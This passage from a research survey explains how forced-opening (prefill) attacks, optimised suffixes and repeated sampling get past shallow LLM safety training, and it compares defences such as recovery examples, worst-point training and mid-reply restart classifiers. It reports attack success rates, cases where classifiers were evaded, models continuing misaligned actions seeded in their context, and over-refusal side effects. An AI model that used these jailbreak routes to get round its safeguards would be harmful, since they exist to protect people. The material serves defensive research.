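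A related restriction covers the conversation before the reply. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* describes a policy under which callers who send back a model's earlier reasoning can no longer alter the messages, tools or system prompt that came before it. They can still make such edits if they use a setting that discards the affected reasoning and lets the conversation continue. The policy applies to new accounts on several recent models and to all accounts on Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2. Its stated purpose is to prevent distillation, in which someone trains another model on Claude's output, so any protection it gives against planted text is a side effect.

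Closing the interface changes who can run the test but not the model's tendencies, which Anthropic still tests for. Anthropic's June 2026 *System Card* for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 describes Mythos 5 as "somewhat more vulnerable than other recent Claude models to prefill attacks". Mythos 5 was then the most capable model Anthropic had trained, so greater capability had not removed the weakness. Fable 5 has the same weights with extra safeguards.

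The system card also reports that when the supplied text showed the model taking misaligned actions on its own initiative, Mythos 5 continued them more readily than earlier models did. The UK AI Security Institute saw the same in its own testing. Anthropic judged this tendency neither fully novel nor actively dangerous.

The work on recognition makes it hard to say what changed between models. Mythos 5 might be worse at recovering from a bad start, or less inclined to notice or reject text it didn't write. In tests with longer records of an agent's actions, Wang and colleagues found that models sometimes denied writing the inserted turns, and that the rate depended strongly on the dataset, whether the task had succeeded and hidden formatting details. A difference between two models on such a test could come from any of these. Reporting how often each model recognised the inserted text and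 how often it continued would help to separate these explanations.

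## Training methods that extend the signal to later steps

Forced openings seem to succeed because safety training rarely sent a signal to the middle of a harmful reply. If so, training that sends a signal there should make forced openings fail. DRTune confirmed a similar prediction for images, where a signal at early denoising steps produced the symmetrical layouts that other methods had failed to produce. Several groups have tried training language models on later parts of a reply, and it mostly works, though the protection weakens as a reply moves away from the situations that training covered.

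### Recovery examples

A recovery example is a training example in which a reply begins harmfully and then turns to a refusal. Qi and colleagues built theirs from 256 triplets, each containing a harmful request x, a harmful answer h and a refusal r. Training puts the first k tokens of the harmful answer into the reply and teaches the model to continue with the refusal. The loss, averaged over the data, is

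0.2 × [−log P(r | x, first k tokens of h)] + 0.8 × [−log P(y′ | x′)]

Half the time k is 0, which gives an ordinary refusal. Otherwise it is a random number from 1 to 100. The harmful tokens serve only as context, so the model does not learn to produce them. The second term uses harmless instructions x′ with answers y′ that the original model wrote, which keeps the model's everyday behaviour roughly unchanged.

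A trainer can construct replies that begin a harmful answer and then refuse, although people don't write them and aligned models almost never sample them. An aligned model that has read 60 tokens of a harmful answer gives a refusal very little probability, so training on such a reply pushes the model towards the refusal's first token almost as strongly as possible, even at position 61.

Qi and colleagues could not repeat the original safety training of Llama-2-7B-Chat, which is not public, so they trained the finished model further. The table shows attack success rates before and after this further training, for forced openings and for the automated search (which adds a suffix to the request) and repeated sampling described earlier.

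| Attack | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Forced opening, 5 tokens | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| Forced opening, 10 tokens | 51.5% | 2.9% |
| Forced opening, 20 tokens | 56.1% | 3.4% |
| Forced opening, 40 tokens | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| Optimised suffix, HEx-PHI requests | 36.5% | 18.4% |
| Optimised suffix, AdvBench requests | 65.6% | 19.0% |
| Repeated sampling, HEx-PHI requests | 54.9% | 11.3% |
| Repeated sampling, MaliciousInstruct requests | 84.3% | 1.0% |

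Training on recovery examples cut the success rate of forced openings by more than 90%, but it cut the success rate of optimised suffixes on the same requests by only half. The suffix attack changes the request, which recovery examples leave unchanged, and the search for a suffix can adapt to the model under attack.

The training also raised the per-token KL divergence from the base model at later positions in harmful answers, so it changed the divergence profile as well as the behaviour. General usefulness fell slightly. On AlpacaEval, where a judge compares a model's answers with those of an older OpenAI model, the win rate fell from 51.8% to 49.5%.

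A before-and-after comparison can't show that the harmful openings caused the difference, because the model also received extra training on ordinary refusals. A later study controlled for that extra training.

### Training on the worst point in a reply

Lyu and colleagues trained three copies of Llama-2-7B-Chat on the same 256 triplets, along with everyday instructions. The first copy learned to refuse from the start of the reply. The second learned to refuse after a 50-token harmful opening, which is a simplified, fixed-length version of recovery training. The third learned to refuse after a 50-token harmful passage that interrupts a refusal.

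For this last copy, the method tries the passage at 32 random places in each refusal and trains on the one with the highest score. The score is the average log-probability per token of continuing the harmful answer, minus the same average for the most likely of four stock refusals. A high score means that, per token, the model is much more likely to continue than to refuse. The scores change as the model learns, so training keeps moving to the places where the model is currently weakest.

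The table shows attack success rates with 50 harmful tokens.

| Training | Passage partway through a refusal | Passage at the start of the reply |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary refusals | 80.4% | 80.4% |
| Recovery from harmful openings | 22.3% | 9.0% |
| Recovery from the worst point | 3.4% | 11.0% |

Training on ordinary refusals to the same requests left the model highly vulnerable in both tests. The text that comes before the refusal in training evidently makes the difference. This is the best evidence in the literature that the weakness comes from situations missing from training, because the data were otherwise the same.

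Each method gives the best protection in the situations it trained on. Training on harmful openings carries over only partly to interrupted refusals, while worst-point training carries over almost completely to forced openings, where the gap between 9.0% and 11.0% is within the variation between runs. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the two methods tied at 4.2% on forced openings of 50 tokens, and worst-point training did better at 100 tokens (23.1% against 29.0%). On Gemma-2-9b-it, training on harmful openings led by about five points at both 50 and 75 tokens.

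Protection also weakens as the forced opening gets longer. Both methods trained on passages of 50 tokens, and with forced openings of 100 tokens, about 21% of attacks on Llama-2 succeeded against each method. This may be partly because a longer harmful passage is harder to abandon, regardless of training.

The study has no version that picks places at random instead of searching for the worst ones, so the benefit could come mostly from covering the whole reply. The scoring is also crude, because an attack counts as successful if none of a list of refusal phrases appears in the next 50 tokens. This favours models that have learned stock phrases, and it would count a reply that apologised and then helped as a failed attack.

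Worst-point training also helped against four automated attacks on the request. The most effective attack's success rate fell from 34.5% to 2.5% on 200 requests from the HarmBench benchmark. This compares the trained model with the original, so it doesn't show that worst-point training has an advantage over ordinary recovery examples.

### Young's recovery penalty

Young writes the same aim into the training objective, by adding a penalty for failing to recover:

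μ × Σ_t γ^(t−1) × [1 − P(recovery token at position t)]

The penalty is an average over a chosen set of harmful openings, whether or not the model would write them. The recovery tokens are words such as "Sorry". The weight μ sets the penalty's strength, and γ, which is at most 1, can make later positions count for less.

Past the harm horizon, the best solution has a simple form. The odds of an event with probability p are p / (1 − p), and the log-odds are the logarithm of that. If p₀ is the base model's chance of producing a recovery token and p is the new chance, then

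log-odds(p) = log-odds(p₀) + β, where β = μ × γ^(t−1)

The penalty adds a fixed amount, β, to the log-odds. The divergence from the base model at that position is β × p − log(1 − p₀ + p₀ × e^β). The table gives the values for a base model that recovers with probability 0.001.

| Penalty weight, β | Chance of a recovery token | KL divergence from the base model |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.001 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.13 | 0.51 |
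| 8 | 0.75 | 4.6 |

The last figure is more than twice the peak that Bach and colleagues measured at the opening of real replies. But a model can recover at any point in a reply. If it had a 0.13 chance at each of 20 consecutive tokens, about 94% of its replies would contain a recovery token, compared with 2% for the base model. A modest weight over many positions could therefore be enough.

Young expects deeper alignment to reduce fluency or knowledge somewhat, because the total divergence keeps growing as the penalty covers more positions. Setting γ below 1 limits the total but weakens the protection at later tokens. With μ = 8 and γ = 0.99, the chance of recovery in this example drops from 0.75 at the first token to about 0.02 at the hundredth.

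In practice the KL penalty may be much smaller than the table suggests, because the objective averages it over the model's own replies, which seldom contain harmful openings. As Young notes in an appendix, this multiplies the effective weight at an opening by the ratio of its frequency in the chosen collection to its frequency in the model's own replies. Any real loss of ability would then come mainly through shared parameters, which the exact solution ignores by letting the probabilities in each context vary freely.

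The paper reports no experiment, and the penalty would probably have two problems in practice. First, the initial push on the recovery tokens is β × p₀ × (1 − p₀), or about 0.005 when the weight β is 5, so gradient descent would start very slowly. A recovery example gives a push of 0.999 because it uses the logarithm of the probability. Second, the penalty counts single tokens, so a model could satisfy it fully by writing "I" and then continuing with the harmful answer. The harm term cannot correct this past the horizon. Recovery examples avoid this second problem because they train the model on the whole refusal.

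### Finishing what safety training began

Bach and colleagues use the difference between the base and aligned models as a guide to what safety training left unfinished. Their completion method has two parts. The model learns to imitate a teacher whose raw token scores are

teacher = aligned + 0.2 × (aligned − base)

so the teacher exaggerates every change that safety training made. On harmful text, a further penalty acts on the 100 tokens that the base model favours most relative to the aligned one. It equals the sum of the squares of their raw scores.

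The table shows the results, with accuracy on MMLU, a general-knowledge test, as a check on ability.

| Model | Attack success, before | After | MMLU, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 23.0% | 0.5% | 45.0% | 44.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 90.1% | 14.8% | 68.0% | 68.9% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct | 85.9% | 44.3% | 71.8% | 71.8% |
| Qwen-3-8B-Instruct | 96.1% | 16.4% | 73.0% | 72.7% |

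The training barely changed general knowledge, but the protection varied a lot, and Qwen-2.5 still failed almost half the time. On Llama-2, Bach and colleagues also tested recovery examples, which worked almost as well as completion training, a more elaborate method that targets individual tokens. Forced openings succeeded 0.5% of the time after completion training and 0.8% after recovery training. After later fine-tuning on harmless data, both models gave harmful replies to 4.4% of requests.

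The token penalty's contribution is also unclear. Penalising the square of a score pulls it towards zero from either side, so a token with a negative score becomes more likely. Most of the benefit could come from the teacher.

The completion method can restore ordinary refusal without much improving recovery from a forced opening. Bach and colleagues fine-tuned aligned models on everyday instructions, which weakened their refusals, and then applied the method as a repair. Harmful replies to direct requests fell from between 21% and 26% to 1% or less, but forced openings still succeeded 44.5% of the time, close to the 47.4% measured before the fine-tuning.

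### Reinforcement learning from bad beginnings

Reinforcement learning can also reach these situations if the trainer supplies them. *Large Reasoning Models Learn Better Alignment from Flawed Thinking* (2025) introduced RECAP, which starts some of a reasoning model's practice replies with flawed reasoning from another model. The update covers only the tokens the model adds. This addresses the problem of rare states, since the model can earn a reward for recovering from a bad start without first having to produce one itself.

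The flawed reasoning is unsafe when the request is harmful and too cautious when it is harmless. Including the overcautious reasoning helps prevent the model from learning to refuse whenever its reasoning starts oddly.

RECAP rewards only the final answer, so a model could keep reasoning unsafely and still score well. *Towards Mitigating Deceptive Safety Alignment in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) uses the same kind of opening for half its training data and adds a reward for the reasoning, so the reasoning and the answer have to agree.

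### Starting the reply again

An older approach lets the model abandon a reply. *Backtracking Improves Generation Safety* (2024) trains a model to output a special reset token after writing something unsafe, and then to write a new reply from scratch. The unsafe text stays in the context during the second attempt, but the user never sees it. The second attempts were almost always safe. *Reinforcement Learning with Backtracking Feedback* (2026) proposes a version that needs less compute, in which the model outputs the type of violation and removes only the last few tokens.

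*Any-Depth Alignment* (Zhang, Estornell and colleagues, 2025) uses a restart that needs no further training. Chat models read conversations with fixed markers that show who is speaking, and in safety training a refusal comes right after the marker that opens the model's turn. About every 100 tokens, a program copies the unfinished reply, adds that marker to the end of the copy and lets the model write up to 20 more tokens. If these contain a refusal, the program ends the reply with it. Otherwise, it discards the copy and the reply continues.

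A second version passes the model's internal state at the added marker to a linear classifier instead of having the model write extra text. The classifier is trained beforehand to separate harmful replies from harmless ones. Zhang and colleagues presented both versions at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, in 2026.

The table shows how often each defence caught a harmful reply on Gemma-2-9b-it after a forced opening of 500 tokens. The ranges cover four sets of harmful requests.

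| Defence | Replies refused or stopped |
|---|---|
| None | 0–1.3% |
| Recovery examples | 47.0–61.3% |
| Added marker, model writes on | 79.2–93.6% |
| Asking the model whether its reply is harmful | 95.0–99.2% |
| Separate safety model (Granite Guardian) | 95.6–99.6% |
| Added marker, linear classifier | 99.7–100% |

A model that almost never stopped by itself refused in most cases once it could begin a new turn. Its weights had not changed, so it must already have been able to refuse this material, but nothing had triggered that ability. The method recreates, deep in a reply, the position where training had been strong, rather than extending training to later tokens. One would expect this to work if safety training is local.

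This may also explain why 256 recovery examples can have such a large effect. They might only need to connect the model's existing ability to recognise harm with its existing ability to refuse. Bach and colleagues found a hint of the same gap between recognition and refusal in Qwen-3-8B. Under forced openings, the original model explicitly considered safety in 145 of 384 replies but gave a harmful answer in 136 of those. After completion training, it explicitly considered safety in 231 replies, 196 of which were safe.

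The restart works only as well as the original safety training. It cut the average success rate of four automated attacks from 72.0% to 7.5% on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, but only from 98.0% to 60.0% on Ministral-8B. The classifier reduced both rates to 2.0%.

The classifier is weaker evidence about what the model itself can do, since it shows that information about harm is present, not that the model would act on it. According to the paper's appendix, a misaligned GPT model wrote both the harmful training texts and the forced openings in the test, so the classifier might partly have learned that model's style. Style can't explain the results on automated attacks, though, because the model under test wrote the harmful text in those.

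The classifier adds about 25 milliseconds per check, however long the reply. It needs access to the model's internal state, and a few harmful tokens may reach the user before a check stops the reply. Anyone who runs the model on their own computer can switch the classifier off.

### What deeper training costs

Recovery examples have performed less well in other groups' tests than in the original paper. When Zhang and colleagues tested recovery-trained versions of Llama-2 and Gemma-2, refusal rates averaged about 40% after a 500-token opening, much lower than after short openings. But 500 tokens is five times the length of the longest opening in the training data, so the training did generalise to some extent.

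Recovery training cut the average success rate of the four automated attacks from 47.0% to 12.0% on Llama-2. On Gemma-2 the average fell only from 76.5% to 62.5%, and one attack's success rate rose slightly, from 92% to 94%. How much recovery training helps against attacks other than forced openings seems to depend heavily on the model.

The gains can also disappear quickly. After 50 steps of fine-tuning on harmless instructions, a recovery-trained Gemma-2 refused only 10% of the time after a forced 100-token opening, down from 90%. Qi and colleagues found that recovery training made Llama-2's safety more durable under harmless fine-tuning, and Bach and colleagues found the same, but both tested harmful requests without a forced opening. Later fine-tuning may erase the ability to recover long before it erases ordinary refusals. Fine-tuning on harmful data still broke the recovery-trained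 Llama-2's safety, though often less severely than the original model's.

The linear classifier held up better, still catching over 99% of 100-token openings after 1,000 steps of harmless fine-tuning. But one automated attack evaded it 34% to 50% of the time on the fine-tuned Gemma-2.

A model that has learned to break off a harmful reply might also break off a harmless one. Zhang and colleagues conclude that recovery training substantially increases refusals of harmless requests, often to more than 10%. On seven ordinary benchmarks, the recovery-trained Gemma-2 refused 2% of questions or fewer, about the same as the original model. On XSTest, a set of harmless questions with alarming words in them, the reported figures are 12.8% for the recovery-trained model and 14.0% for the original, but it is unclear from the paper whether the 12.8% is a total or an increase.

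Other researchers do plan for this problem. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2025), which uses recovery training as a baseline, adds 500 harmless but suspicious-looking requests to the training data for its own method. Lyu and colleagues report neither general ability nor refusals of harmless requests, so it is unknown whether worst-point training makes either worse. Young cautions that stopping partway through a reply can sometimes be worse than finishing it and adding context.

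*ShallowDefend* deliberately concentrates safety in the explicit decision that the model writes before its reply, instead of using deeper training. In tests on 104 held-out harmful turns, training strengthened both the decision and the reply, and changing the sampling settings no longer bypassed the safeguard. Because the decision steers everything after it, the design still depends on who can write it.
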